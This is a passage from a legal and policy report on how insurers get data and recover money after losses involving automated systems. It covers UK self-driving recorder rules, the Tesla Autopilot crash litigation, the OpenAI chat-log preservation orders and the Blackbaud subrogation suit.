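The insurer can sue for almost four years after the company may have deleted the data. A well-run insurer would request all the data while handling the cyclist's claim. But at that stage it might need only the record showing that the car was driving itself. If it left the sensor data for later, it could still have a valid right to recover in 2033 but be unable to prove a defect.

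In England and Wales, the three-year period for bringing an injury claim normally starts at the age of 18 for an injured child. A ten-year-old hit by a car could therefore bring a claim until the age of 21, but the company could delete the data when the child was 13. One solution would be to require the company to keep data from every journey for longer. Requiring this only when the company knows that someone has been hurt would be less intrusive.

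Recommendation 74 would require whoever controls a vehicle's data to disclose it to insurers when they need it to decide claims fairly and accurately. The Commissions wanted this to be a legal duty because it would give the controller a clear legal basis for sharing the data and would reassure people worried about insurer choice. They feared that self-driving companies might release data only to an insurer the company had chosen, which would force customers to buy from that insurer.

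The wording leaves unclear whether insurers can get the records they need to recover their payments from the manufacturer. To decide the victim's claim, an insurer must know whether the car was driving itself and whether it caused the accident. It needs test results, earlier complaints and details of the software only when it pursues the manufacturer, which could argue that such records are not necessary to decide an insurance claim. The government would have to write the duty more broadly if it wanted to help insurers prove defects as well as pay victims.

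The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government require data sharing when it authorises a vehicle or licenses the operator of a driverless service, but the Act doesn't itself impose a duty to disclose. Permits for automated passenger services may also include conditions on sharing information with private businesses, and the Act gives insurers as an example.

If there is no duty to share data, the Department for Transport expects insurers, customers and data holders to make their own agreements, perhaps through terms in the motor policy. That could work when an insurer wants data from a car it covers, but it would not help the insurer of a motorcyclist who swerved to avoid a self-driving car, because neither the motorcyclist nor the insurer has a contract with the company holding the data.

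### What the recorder keeps

Britain's plans build on the DSSAD, the recorder required in Korean self-driving cars. British officials have helped write guidelines for a fuller version at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common technical rules for vehicles.

For each routine event, the new recorder would store a *timestamp*, a short line of text giving the event and its time. These events would probably include the car starting or ceasing to drive itself, a human braking or steering while the system is on, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and a detected collision. For more serious events, such as a crash, the recorder would also store *time-series data*, a run of measurements showing how the situation developed. These measurements would probably include sensor data, the car's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering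 the system requested.

Timestamps can establish whether section 2 applies, but time-series data are more useful for recovery because they let an investigator compare what the sensors detected, what the software requested and what the car did. If the software requested hard braking and the car barely slowed, the fault is probably in the brakes. It is more likely to be in the software if the sensors detected a cyclist five seconds before the impact and the software requested no braking. Korean investigators made a similar comparison after a test car left a bus stop, but they had more data than the law requires ordinary cars to record.

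Chen and Hynd point out that ordinary event data recorders may miss light impacts, including collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. The DSSAD should also record these, and cases in which the system fails and falls back to a safer state. It needs a reliable trigger. One Korean test car did not detect that another car had hit it, and after a similar failure the insurer would have only the routine timestamps.

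Even good time-series data may not prove a defect, because they cover only one car's behaviour. The developer would still hold most of the evidence of how the software performed in testing and in similar situations on the road.

UN News (2026) reported in June that new UN rules for automated driving would require vehicles to have such a recorder. Manufacturers would also have to operate audited safety management systems, justify their test methods and monitor how their vehicles perform after sale. According to a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months.

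Its technical details kept changing until late in the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a 2026 proposal to make the recorder save images from the seven seconds before and after a serious event. The expert group on recorders had agreed to make the images mandatory. The images could be very useful to insurers, since they may show that a pedestrian was plainly visible even if the software failed to detect anyone.

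GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance under which anyone with permission could retrieve the data through a connection that follows a public standard, whether the data are in the car or elsewhere, so an insurer would not need different equipment for each carmaker. The car would also have to display information about when self-driving was switched on and off, although data protection rules could restrict access to the exact times.

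Even when the data are in a common format, insurers need permission to use them, and the data must be kept long enough to be used. In December 2025 the Department for Transport noted that the UN recorder guidelines set no retention period, so Britain would have to add the 39-month requirement itself.

### How much insurers should get

The Department for Transport says British insurers have shown interest in more data than they need to decide who was liable. In December 2025 the government was still discussing with insurers and manufacturers what data companies should share, how quickly and in what format.

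Insurers need crash data quickly, because until they learn whether the car was driving itself, they cannot be sure whether they owe the person in the driving seat anything. CIR Magazine's *Automated Vehicles* argues that data should arrive at the earliest opportunity so that insurers and consumers are not left in uncertainty. Without fast data, a scheme meant to pay victims promptly could replace delays in court with delays in handling claims. But insurers need only a few timestamps to establish whether the car was driving itself, so a rule could require companies to supply those within a day and allow longer for the sensor data.

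The Department for Transport reports that manufacturers generally support sharing data that help insurers decide who was liable, but want the amount to be proportionate to the purpose. They also worry about exposing commercially sensitive information. Insurers want to use the data for other purposes too, such as setting premiums. They would also like data from self-driving cars that may have caused a crash between other vehicles, for example by braking suddenly and making two cars behind collide.

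The request for data about other vehicles' crashes is fairly persuasive. A self-driving car could cause an accident without being hit, in which case its collision detector may record nothing and the victims would need another way to establish what it did. The difficulty is deciding which car's data to hand over. An insurer should probably have to identify a particular vehicle and give some reason to suspect it, since a request for data on every self-driving car in the area would expose many people's journeys.

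Using the data to set premiums is harder to justify under a duty meant for claims. Premiums that reflect how safely each system drives would reward the developers of safer systems, perhaps more reliably than occasional recovery claims. But insurers could learn a lot about safety from totals for each model and software version, without knowing where individual customers went.

Cost is a weak objection to keeping the timestamps. A car that made 50 entries a day, at 100 bytes each, would produce about 6 megabytes over 39 months, roughly as much as one or two phone photographs. The records of a million cars would fit on a single large hard drive, although keeping them secure and backed up would cost more than the drive. Video and sensor data are far bulkier. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from Europe's car parts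 suppliers, warns that requirements to keep non-essential data would needlessly raise the cost of cloud storage. That is a reasonable argument against storing continuous video from every trip, but timestamps take up too little space for it to apply to them.

Privacy is a better reason for caution, and it applies to the small files too. The draft UN rules attach a location to each timestamp. A list of every place where someone switched self-driving on or off over three years could reveal their home, workplace and doctor. Nearly all the entries would come from journeys on which nothing went wrong.

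Deleting records of uneventful journeys early would protect most people's privacy, but it could destroy evidence. Claims often arrive close to the three-year limit. If the car did not detect the collision, the insurer would have no crash record and might need the routine entries to find out whether the car was at the scene and driving itself. A sensible compromise would be to keep those entries for the full period but release only the few minutes around an alleged accident. The company would carry most of the privacy risk because it would have to keep the whole history secure.

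Carmakers have also complained that countries ask for different data. In *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, objected that some governments wanted extra items such as location, which the UN's earlier rule for automated lane-keeping did not require. This objection is weaker now that the draft UN rules include location. Insurers add that German law already requires it.

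Allchorne (2026), in *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?*, a sponsored article from the law firm DAC Beachcroft, recommends that insurers request only core sets of data if they can. Smaller requests should get insurers the data faster and cause fewer privacy disputes. Core data may be enough to pay victims, but an insurer that never asks for more will struggle to recover its payout from a developer.

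Injured people may also need the data, because they have to show that the car was driving itself, but Recommendation 74 would help only insurers. The insurer will usually accept a clear record and pay. If it disputes the claim, though, it could have the recorder data while the victim has only memories of the crash. The victim could ask a court to order disclosure, but that would delay compensation that the scheme is meant to provide quickly. A simple remedy would be to require an insurer that receives the data to pass the relevant part to the injured person.

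### No decision yet

The government accepted the Law Commissions' recommendations in August 2022 but has not turned the two on data into binding rules. In a call for evidence that ran from 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026, it said only that it would consider making companies share data with insurers where necessary. It was also considering a rule that data be kept for 39 months, limited to what is needed to investigate claims fairly and accurately, and promised to consult on a specific proposal later. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published that proposal or a response to the call for evidence.

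A British insurer therefore has a statutory duty to pay and a statutory right to recover, but no general right to the data that would help it do either. Until the government decides, an insurer covering a self-driving fleet would be wise to make access to the recorder a term of the policy, and to request the sensor data on the day it learns of a crash.

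## Two US lawsuits over records the developer held

American insurers and accident victims have no general right to see an AI developer's records. They usually have to sue first and then request the records in *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Two recent lawsuits, one over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot and the other over newspaper articles in ChatGPT's answers, show how long this can take. No insurer brought either case, but an insurer that had taken over such a claim would have had the same trouble getting the evidence.

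### What the car sent to Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. While McGee was bending down to look for a dropped phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which spun into 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and killed her (Fortune, 2025). Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Autopilot required the driver to stay alert, so the crash would have fallen outside Britain's scheme and probably outside South Korea's right of recovery.

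After a crash, a Tesla's computer compiles its data into a package that the company calls a *snapshot*, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the files and spreads them across its servers. Tesla can then make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and what it was trying to do. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes this process and the long dispute over whether it had worked in McGee's car.

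*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash and received an automated confirmation from Tesla. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. Within moments, Tesla, which the victims would later sue, held the only copy that was not due to be overwritten.

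### Five years of looking

About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator, David Riso, took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre. One of them, the Autopilot unit, still contained the snapshot. A technician downloaded some data from the other unit and told Riso it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

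Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. In May 2023 they began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla produced footage from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. After two court hearings in spring 2024, Tesla still said it had nothing more to hand over.

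That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers, which the Highway Patrol had kept. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, who uses the name greentheonly, objected because this could set off software updates that might overwrite the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for examining a forensic copy (an exact duplicate) of the unit's contents. In October greentheonly opened the copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with Tesla's confirmation that it had received the snapshot. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

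The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to declare them the winners without a trial, or at least to rule that Autopilot was defective. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken steps to delete the company's central copy. Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she was not persuaded that it had deliberately hidden or tried to destroy evidence. She noted that the plaintiffs now had everything they had asked for, with three months left before trial. Her April 2025 order made Tesla pay the lawyers' and experts' fees reasonably related to obtaining and testing the snapshot and the video.

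This remedy worked only because a second copy existed. If the police had scrapped the computers, the plaintiffs would have had little chance of proving that Tesla's answer was wrong, and the company might have gone on believing it. An insurer investigating a booking agent or a heating agent will usually have no wreckage from which to recover a second copy. Another Florida judge made a harsher finding about Tesla's handling of records in October 2025, ruling that the company had wilfully or deliberately disregarded discovery orders made in 2023, as CleanTechnica (2025) reports.

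The 39-month retention period under consideration in Britain would have ended before the plaintiffs first requested the snapshot, four years after the crash. From 2021, the lawsuit should have protected the data anyway, because US federal rules require a company to take reasonable steps to keep evidence once it expects litigation. But an insurer that had not yet decided whether to sue could not have relied on someone else's lawsuit to preserve the data.

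### What the data showed

In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through Angulo's truck. A car travelling at 62 mph covers about 91 feet a second, so these detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said the logs contained radar readings of the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet, nearly four seconds away.

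The radar readings may have been the more damaging evidence. A car usually needs 250 to 300 feet to stop from that speed, including the driver's reaction time. A warning at 350 feet might have let McGee stop, but one at 170 feet could at best have made the collision less severe. An insurer that received only the camera footage would have known that the Tahoe was visible, but not when the car's systems detected it.

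Both sides claimed that the snapshot helped them. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending. Both could be right, and the data could not settle how to divide the blame between McGee and Tesla. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have *geofenced* Autopilot, meaning blocked drivers from using it on roads for which it was not designed. This argument had little to do with the snapshot. It concerns a feasible alternative design, which plaintiffs prove with engineering documents and experts.

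According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla on 1 August 2025 and held the company 33% responsible for the crash. Of that total, $200 million was punitive damages and about $43 million was compensation. An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. Tesla called that dispute irrelevant when it asked Bloom to throw out the verdict.

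Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in a July brief that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet.

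The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, an insurers' trade group, joined the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which supports Tesla and opposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Insurers sometimes want to recover money from manufacturers, but they also sell manufacturers the liability policies that pay such claims. The insurance industry may therefore support recovery less reliably than an individual insurer with a loss to recoup.

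### The Tahoe's insurer

If an insurer had paid $40,000 for the wrecked Tahoe and its contents, its easiest claim would have been against McGee, who said he had looked away from the road to find his phone. That claim would have needed a police report and perhaps a statement, but nothing from Tesla.

Even with the snapshot, a claim against Tesla would have been a poor investment for the Tahoe's insurer. If Tesla had to pay only its 33% share, the insurer could have recovered at most $13,200. Lakeside Mutual, the insurer in the flooded workshop case, expected to spend $15,000 on its investigation. At that cost, the Tahoe's insurer would have lost $1,800 even if it had won.

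The actual cost would have been far higher. The plaintiffs' lawyers went to two hearings over the data, recovered the computers, negotiated the terms of an inspection, paid forensic experts and then litigated the request for sanctions. Tesla had to reimburse the costs tied to the snapshot, but only after the plaintiffs had paid them and proved that the data existed. The plaintiffs could justify the risk because their claims were worth millions. They also turned down a confidential settlement, which Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister described as "a lot of money". An insurer pursuing $40,000 would almost certainly have accepted a settlement.

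The insurer also could not have waited for them to finish. The jury saw the augmented video more than six years after the crash, and by then the insurer's claim for the truck would very probably have expired. An insurer that had paid Angulo's hospital bills would have been in a better position, because health insurers can often claim repayment from what an injured customer wins.

Large insurers might still benefit from one expensive case if it makes later ones cheaper. Lawyers with other Autopilot claims told Thadani and Siddiqui that the verdict had encouraged them. But greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that the same data recovery method would not work on a car that crashed today.

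### Default deletion and zero retention

Tesla had the crash data but failed to find it. In contrast, many records that would explain an AI agent's mistake are deleted on schedule, and nobody is at fault. Under *default deletion*, a developer erases customers' content after a set time unless something stops it. Under a *zero-retention contract*, the developer processes a customer's requests but keeps neither the requests nor the answers.

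OpenAI uses both for its *API*, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. ChatGPT's consumer versions instead keep a conversation until the user deletes it. The table follows the rules in OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and its last column shows which services came under a May 2025 court order to stop deleting data.

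| Service | What OpenAI ordinarily does | Under the May 2025 order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Keeps chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Lets the customer's administrators set the retention period | No |
| Ordinary API | Removes requests and answers from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
| API with zero retention | Never logs requests or answers | No |

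Suppose Tern, the company whose agent controlled the heating above Ruth Hale's workshop, had built that agent on OpenAI's ordinary API. Lakeside paid Hale three weeks after the flood without asking about AI. After that payment, the insurer would have had about nine days to get OpenAI to save its own copy of the agent's requests from that night, and nobody would have broken a rule by letting the time run out.

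These policies protect the confidential material that businesses send through the API, because a developer cannot leak or misuse data it no longer has. Early deletion by OpenAI also need not destroy the evidence, because API customers can keep their own records. But the insurer then has to depend on the deployer, or on a firm such as Tern in the middle of the chain, to have kept those records.

### The order to stop deleting

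The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT and for reproducing them in answers. Users' conversations could show how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, recounts in *Order* (2025) that the news publishers asked in January 2025 for all such conversations to be saved. Wang refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May Wang ordered it to save from then on all output data it would otherwise delete, even where users or privacy laws called for deletion.

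OpenAI already kept tens of billions of conversations, which would normally be plenty for a sample, but the deleted ones might be different. Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider the order and returned to the example of a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks to have every search erased. If many users did that, a sample of the surviving chats would understate how often copying occurred.

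OpenAI (2025) objected in June that this was speculation. It said the publishers had offered no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide what they had done, and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data they wanted saved would be irrelevant to their claims. It added that hundreds of millions of people had lost the ability to erase conversations about their health, finances and relationships, and that full compliance would take months of engineering work.

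OpenAI's argument about the API was particularly strong because API customers can't select individual entries in its logs for deletion, so the theory that users would delete chats to hide infringement did not apply. The order still covered the ordinary API. On 26 June, Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in place, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

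The order to keep records did not affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to save. Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought that paying API customers might move to providers that could still keep their promises to delete data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported that organisations were hurrying to sign zero-retention agreements. Neither source gives figures, so the size of the shift is unclear. But this is a problem for anyone who wants better evidence, because a broad order to keep records can lead customers to make sure that there are none. A law requiring retention could have the same effect unless it covered zero-retention services.

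OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), which both sides had agreed to. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving data from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named.

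### Twenty million conversations

Saving the chats did not give the publishers access to them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a separate set of 20 million conversations after removing personal details. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), these were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample therefore contained none of the data saved under the May order. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, it also left out deleted chats. Fear of losing those chats was the reason for the May order.

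OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed to include Times articles. This would have exposed far fewer people's chats, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. Tesla's experience shows that a company can search its own servers, report in good faith that it found nothing, and be wrong. Wang rejected the proposal, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The Times told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats and a protective order would restrict their use. That is slightly overstated, since people often reveal who they are in their chats, but the two safeguards greatly reduce the risk.

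The sample had to be large because relevant conversations were rare. If 0.006% of chats were relevant to the case, as OpenAI's own figure implies, a sample of 20 million chats would contain about 1,200 relevant ones, while a sample of 20,000 would probably contain one or two.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, which had only recently come to light, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The conversations predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (*New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, Bloomberg Law, 2026), so they may be better evidence than later chats.

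The publishers asked for sanctions in July. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into a form nobody could search, and that it falsely told the court it had no efficient way to search its data. They say they learned this only in April 2026, when they questioned an OpenAI witness for the second time. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that it never deleted data in response to the litigation. The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion.

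### A $40,000 claim against OpenAI

The publishers said they had needed at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences to get this far. Even at an unrealistically low $5,000 each, the motions alone would have cost $70,000. An insurer with a $40,000 claim could not have afforded to fight for either of Wang's orders, and a judge would probably have found such a demand out of proportion to the sum at stake.

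Lakeside would first want to know what one agent did on one January night, so it could ask OpenAI to save a few hours of records from a single account. Most of OpenAI's objections to the May order would be much weaker against this request, because it would involve no unrelated users' conversations and very little storage. OpenAI agreed to keep saving data from accounts linked to named websites, which suggests that such requests are practical.

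A letter making the request might cost a few hundred dollars. Under the cost rule, the logs were worth up to $9,000 to Lakeside, enough to cover the letter easily, or even one $5,000 motion, but not two. The main obstacle would be time, because Lakeside would have only 30 days to learn that an AI agent was involved, find out that the agent ran on OpenAI's model, and identify the right account. OpenAI might also ignore a letter from an insurer that had not sued it and might have no reason to sue.

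A narrow request would do little to prove a defect. To show that the agent had let pipes freeze in other buildings, Lakeside would need other customers' records, which would again mean requesting a large sample of strangers' data. A fault that occurred in one conversation in a million would appear only about 20 times in a set as large as the one the publishers received. That set contained no API data, so it would not have helped with an agent like Tern's.

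If Tern had a zero-retention contract, even a letter sent on the morning of the flood would have been too late. The agent's requests would survive only if Tern or Northgate, the building's manager, had kept a copy. Lakeside might want to sue both of them.

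## Cyber insurers against Blackbaud: recovering from a software supplier

Outside motoring, the closest thing to a full insurer-pays-first case is a dispute over donor records stolen from Blackbaud, a software supplier. Cyber insurers paid the breach costs of dozens of American schools and charities that used Blackbaud's software, then sued Blackbaud to get the money back. No AI system caused the loss, but the insurers' task was much like that of an insurer that has paid for an AI agent's mistake, because the supplier held most of the evidence and had written the contracts.

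### The attack and the bills

In *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc*, Judge Kathleen Miller (2025) summarised the insurers' complaints, which no court has yet tested at trial. According to the complaints, an attacker used one customer's password to enter Blackbaud's systems on 7 February 2020, and Blackbaud did not notice until May. The attacker copied more than a million files concerning over 13,000 customers, about a quarter of Blackbaud's total. Blackbaud paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the files. It used the file names to work out which customers were affected, but did not analyse what the files contained.

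On 16 July Blackbaud told customers that the attacker had not accessed their donors' personal information, so they did not need to take any action. It also advised them, in a "Toolkit" sent with the notice, to consult lawyers and find out which notification laws applied to them. Within days, Blackbaud learned that the attacker had accessed some unencrypted bank details and social security numbers. It disclosed the full scope at the end of September.

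Many customers investigated for themselves. They hired forensic firms to find out what data they had stored, lawyers to work out whom they had to notify, and mailing firms to send the letters. Some also paid for credit monitoring. Travelers reimbursed 78 customers a total of $1,558,086, an average of about $20,000 each. Philadelphia Indemnity and several other insurers paid over $600,000 more.

Both groups of insurers sued in Delaware, where Blackbaud is incorporated. A $20,000 loss would rarely justify its own lawsuit, but more than $2.1 million in losses with a shared cause might. The insurers therefore described their customers' claims together instead of setting out a separate case for each.

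### Two dismissals

The first complaints failed in March 2024, largely because the insurers were suing over 104 customers' contracts but had not shown the court any of them, and admitted that they did not have them all. Miller's first opinion in the case (2024) also rejected their central argument, that Blackbaud must have broken its promise to protect the data because a thief had taken it. Reasonable security can still fail, and Miller cited a finding that 83% of organisations had more than one data breach in 2022. An insurer that sued an AI developer with a harmful output as its only evidence would probably fail for the same reason.

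The insurers tried again with a sample contract and a much more specific account of what Blackbaud had done wrong. They alleged that it kept unencrypted data on obsolete servers that did not get security updates, and that a former security analyst had warned it about those servers and remote access. A consultant's report had listed precautions that could have stopped the attack, including multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

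The insurers had not yet reached discovery, so they had to base this account on allegations by the Federal Trade Commission and the state attorneys general, and on an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An insurer with a claim against an AI developer may have no similar government investigations to draw on.

The regulators have also put far more financial pressure on Blackbaud than the insurers. In 2023 it agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia, and $3 million to the SEC. The total is nearly 20 times what the insurers are seeking, including the $550,000 in deductibles that Travelers wants to recover for its customers.

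In April 2025 Miller dismissed the new complaints as well, this time without permission to try again. She held that the insurers had to plead separate facts for each customer, including what data it had stored, which privacy laws applied to it and what it had spent money on. Without those facts, Blackbaud could not tell which defences it had against each customer.

Miller also found no adequate link between the spending and any broken promise. The insurers relied on a clause in which Blackbaud promised reasonable efforts to "mitigate any negative consequences" of a breach. Miller thought this could not require Blackbaud to do every customer's legal research after every breach, including breaches that were not its fault. She added that the errors in the July notice could not have caused customers to begin investigating that month, because nobody yet knew the notice was wrong.

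Another insurer had already overcome this obstacle because its policyholder had a better contract. Trinity Health, a hospital group, had an agreement requiring Blackbaud to report within ten days which patients' health information an intruder had accessed. Blackbaud's report did not identify them, so Trinity investigated and found about 3.2 million. When Trinity and its insurer, Aspen American, sued, a federal court in Indiana held in 2023 that they had adequately alleged causation. Trinity could argue that it paid for the investigation because Blackbaud had not supplied a record the contract required.

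This is a useful model for AI contracts. If a deployer's contract entitles it to a prompt report on what an agent did, a developer that fails to provide one breaches the contract and directly causes the cost of reconstructing events. The insurer can claim that cost without proving that the agent was defective, but it would still need to prove a defect or another breach to recover the rest of the loss.

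### The appeal

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed Miller's decision on 13 February 2026. In the appeal of the same name, Chief Justice Seitz (2026) wrote for the court that the insurers had given enough detail. They had named each of the 97 customers still in the case and identified the contract the customers shared, the ways Blackbaud had broken it and the similar costs that followed. Blackbaud could learn the details of each customer's spending in discovery. It also had little ground to complain about a lack of information, because it controlled the systems and knew what the attacker had accessed.

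Seitz distinguished a group of New York cases in which health insurers and hospitals sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. Those claimants had not identified the patients, whose illnesses and histories differed. If one AI booking agent reserves the wrong dates for 500 businesses on the same standard contract, their insurers can cite *Blackbaud*. Claims over a chatbot that gives 500 people different bad medical advice look more like the tobacco cases.

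On causation, the court asked only whether Blackbaud's breaches could have been a substantial factor in causing the costs, which is normally a question for trial. Besides relying on the mitigation clause, the insurers alleged that Blackbaud had failed to secure the data and then left its customers to deal with the consequences.

The parties still disagree about whether the customers had to spend the money. Blackbaud's *Appellee's Answering Brief* (2025) calls the expenses voluntary, because Blackbaud had told these customers that no sensitive data was involved and because no contract term required it to reimburse them. Travelers replied that Blackbaud itself had advised customers to take these steps. Travelers has the stronger argument on early legal advice, which the Toolkit told customers to get. Blackbaud has the stronger argument on credit monitoring and letters to donors, because the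 insurers have not alleged that any of their customers received the later notice about bank details and Social Security numbers. Some customers may therefore have paid to protect donors who were not at risk.

*Del. Blackbaud Ruling Signals A New Era For Cyberinsurance* (Teppler and Davis, 2026) calls the case a landmark, whereas *Halprin in Law360* (Haynes Boone, 2026) stresses that the court decided it on technical procedural grounds. Both descriptions are fair. The ruling makes it cheaper to start a recovery suit over many small losses, which should help insurers negotiate settlements. But Blackbaud can still raise defences against individual customers after discovery, and insurers would lose much of the saving if they then had to prove 97 separate losses.

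The case has also been slow. Six years after the attack, the insurers had won only the right to continue their suit, and the trial court does not appear to have published a ruling on the merits since. An AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would have erased them years earlier, unless someone had asked it to keep them.

### Terms that defeat good evidence

Blackbaud's contracts limited what customers could recover, and even perfect logs would not remove those limits. The contracts capped each customer's recovery for breach of contract or negligence at $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. They also ruled out *consequential damages*, which are knock-on losses rather than losses caused directly by the breach of contract.

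To see how such terms work, suppose a customer spent $60,000 after the breach. Its insurer paid $50,000, and the customer bore a $10,000 deductible. The customer had paid Blackbaud $30,000 in fees over the previous six months.

| Contract term | Effect on the $60,000 claim |
|---|---|
| Cap of $25,000 or six months' fees | The insurer and customer can recover at most $30,000 between them |
| No consequential damages | They recover nothing if a court treats the spending as a knock-on loss |
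| No assignment without the supplier's consent | The insurer may be unable to claim the $10,000 deductible on the customer's behalf |
| Promise of "commercially reasonable" security only | They recover nothing for the theft itself unless Blackbaud's security fell below that standard |
| Waiver of subrogation | The insurer recovers nothing, though the customer may still sue for its deductible |

The first four terms come from Blackbaud's contracts. The court opinions do not mention a waiver of subrogation in those contracts, and such a waiver would probably have defeated the insurers' claims at once.

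The ban on consequential damages is probably the biggest remaining threat to the insurers, because it could defeat their whole claim. They argue that the expenses were direct losses and that the ban is unenforceable under New York law, which governs the contracts. Seitz put off ruling on such limits until a later stage. The analyst's warnings may matter then, because ignored warnings helped the bank get past an alarm company's liability cap in the Manhattan burglary case. But the *Blackbaud* insurers did not appeal the dismissal of their negligence claims, which may make it harder for them to argue from the warnings.

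The ban on assignment has mattered less. Blackbaud used it to attack Travelers' claim for the deductibles, which the customers had paid themselves. On appeal, Blackbaud accepted that the insurers could bring the customers' contract claims. This suggests that an AI developer could not use a similar clause to stop ordinary subrogation.

AI developers' liability caps can be tighter than Blackbaud's. Anthropic's 12-month cap, for example, lacks the $25,000 minimum in Blackbaud's. If 97 customers each paid $250 a month, their insurers could recover at most $291,000 under such a cap, compared with over $2.4 million under Blackbaud's terms. Arbitration clauses like Anthropic's and OpenAI's could also prevent a customer's insurer from suing in a court that allows pooled claims.

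Blackbaud now sells an AI agent that automates some of a charity's contact with donors, generally for tens of thousands of dollars a year (Blackbaud, 2026). If the agent sent donors one another's giving histories, the charity would need to hire lawyers and send letters to donors, as charities did in 2020. Under the old contract terms, a charity paying $40,000 a year for the agent could recover at most $25,000.

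Law360's *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* quotes lawyers who expect suppliers to respond to the 2026 ruling by limiting their liability or blocking subrogation. They also expect insurers to look more closely at their customers' supplier contracts before selling a policy. If insurers charged more to cover businesses that had signed away the right to recover, developers could face some pressure even without lawsuits. Small deployers would benefit least, since they can rarely negotiate a large developer's standard terms.

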